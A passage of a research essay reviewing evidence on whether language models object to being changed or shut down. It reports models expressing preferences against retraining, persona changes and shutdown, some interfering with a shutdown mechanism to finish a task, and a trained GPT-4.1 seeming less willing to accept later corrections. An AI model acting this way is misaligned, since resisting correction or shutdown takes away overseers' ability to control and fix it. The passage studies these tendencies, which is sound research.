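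It may also help explain why training GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious had such wide effects. The training contradicted the model's usual denial of consciousness but didn't have to override the association between being conscious and deserving moral consideration. The commenter's ratings suggest that GPT-4.1 already had that association, so the new claim could affect the model's related views through it.

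Tests of belief depth also can't rule out that a model is playing a role or holds the belief only in some contexts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether document training has implanted a belief requires the same methods as checking any other belief. Knowing how researchers tried to implant a belief therefore doesn't make it easier to confirm that the model holds it.

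### Do models object to being changed?

Researchers have often simply asked models whether they would accept a change to their objectives. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reproduces a test question in which programmers want to replace the model's objective with a slightly different but equally neutral one, and the model is asked whether it consents. Some versions of the test first instruct the model to accept such changes. If it then consents, it may only be following that instruction.

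*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises questionnaire results from Perez and colleagues. Larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback were more inclined to avoid shutdown. In a later experiment, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. This is closer to the caretaker's reason for resisting, because a model can't complete its task after shutdown. The steering study warns that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't show that a model has a goal of self-preservation.

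The most relevant evidence on changes to beliefs and values comes from the trained GPT-4.1. Changes to its persona were among the things it had come to dislike most. According to a commenter on *Consciousness Cluster*, in longer conversations it was also uncomfortable with researchers training models on made-up facts, which is roughly what editing a prior would involve. These objections may come from moral views it held before the training. In the other commenter's test, the original GPT-4.1 gave −5, the lowest possible rating, to altering a conscious AI's values or persona without its input, and −3 to training such an AI on false documents.

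Chua and colleagues tested these attitudes after training the model to say it was conscious. The objections therefore resemble those of an edited caretaker that doesn't want to be changed again, and they don't show that the original GPT-4.1 objected to the training. But they suggest a problem for developers, because training a model to say it is conscious may make it less willing to accept later corrections, including one that reverses the training.

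Another approach is to let models change themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, in nine runs each. None developed values oriented towards deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm, and three values appeared in most runs of every model. These results are encouraging, but they aren't clear evidence of goal stability, because Gemini kept switching between personas and never settled on a distinctive set of values. An agent that judged each rewrite by its current values would have changed only in ways that didn't matter to it, so either Gemini didn't judge its rewrites this way or it didn't care which persona it had.

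### Do the preferences fit together?

A model that says it dislikes deletion may not have a stable view about how much it would give up to avoid it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game in which a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. They told the model to maximise its points, but warned that choosing 3 would bring a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The penalty's severity ranged from 0 to 10. In another version there was no penalty, and choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model played 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

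A model with coherent preferences would choose 3 if avoiding the penalty was worth less to it than one point, and 2 if it was worth more. It would never choose 1, because 2 avoids the penalty at least as well and earns more points.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six kinds of penalty or reward, making 48 combinations. The level of the penalty or reward made a statistically significant difference to the model's choices in 23 combinations, and 15 had a switching point within the range tested. They found meaningful coherence in only about one combination in ten: 5 of the 48 (10.4%) according to their abstract, but 8.3%, which would be 4, according to their introduction. They detected no trade-off in 26 combinations (54.2%).

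The absence of a trade-off is weak evidence against coherence. A model that always chooses 3 might be maximising points alone, as instructed, and one that always chooses 2 might give more weight to avoiding even the mildest penalty than to gaining a point. Both would be maximising an ordinary utility function. The unstable switching that Mikaelson and colleagues found in 45.8% of combinations is stronger evidence, because a model that switches back and forth as the penalty gets worse isn't applying a fixed exchange rate between points and penalties. But the models date from 2025 and had to answer with a single digit, so current models might do better, especially if they can reason before answering.

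These results are compatible with the shifts in GPT-4.1. A model can consistently say that deletion, monitoring and changes to its persona are bad without there being a stable amount it would give up to avoid any of them. The caretaker would give up at most 2.8 a day to prevent the edit. Researchers have no such number for a model that switches erratically in the points game, so they can't predict from its stated objections how much it would sacrifice to avoid being changed.
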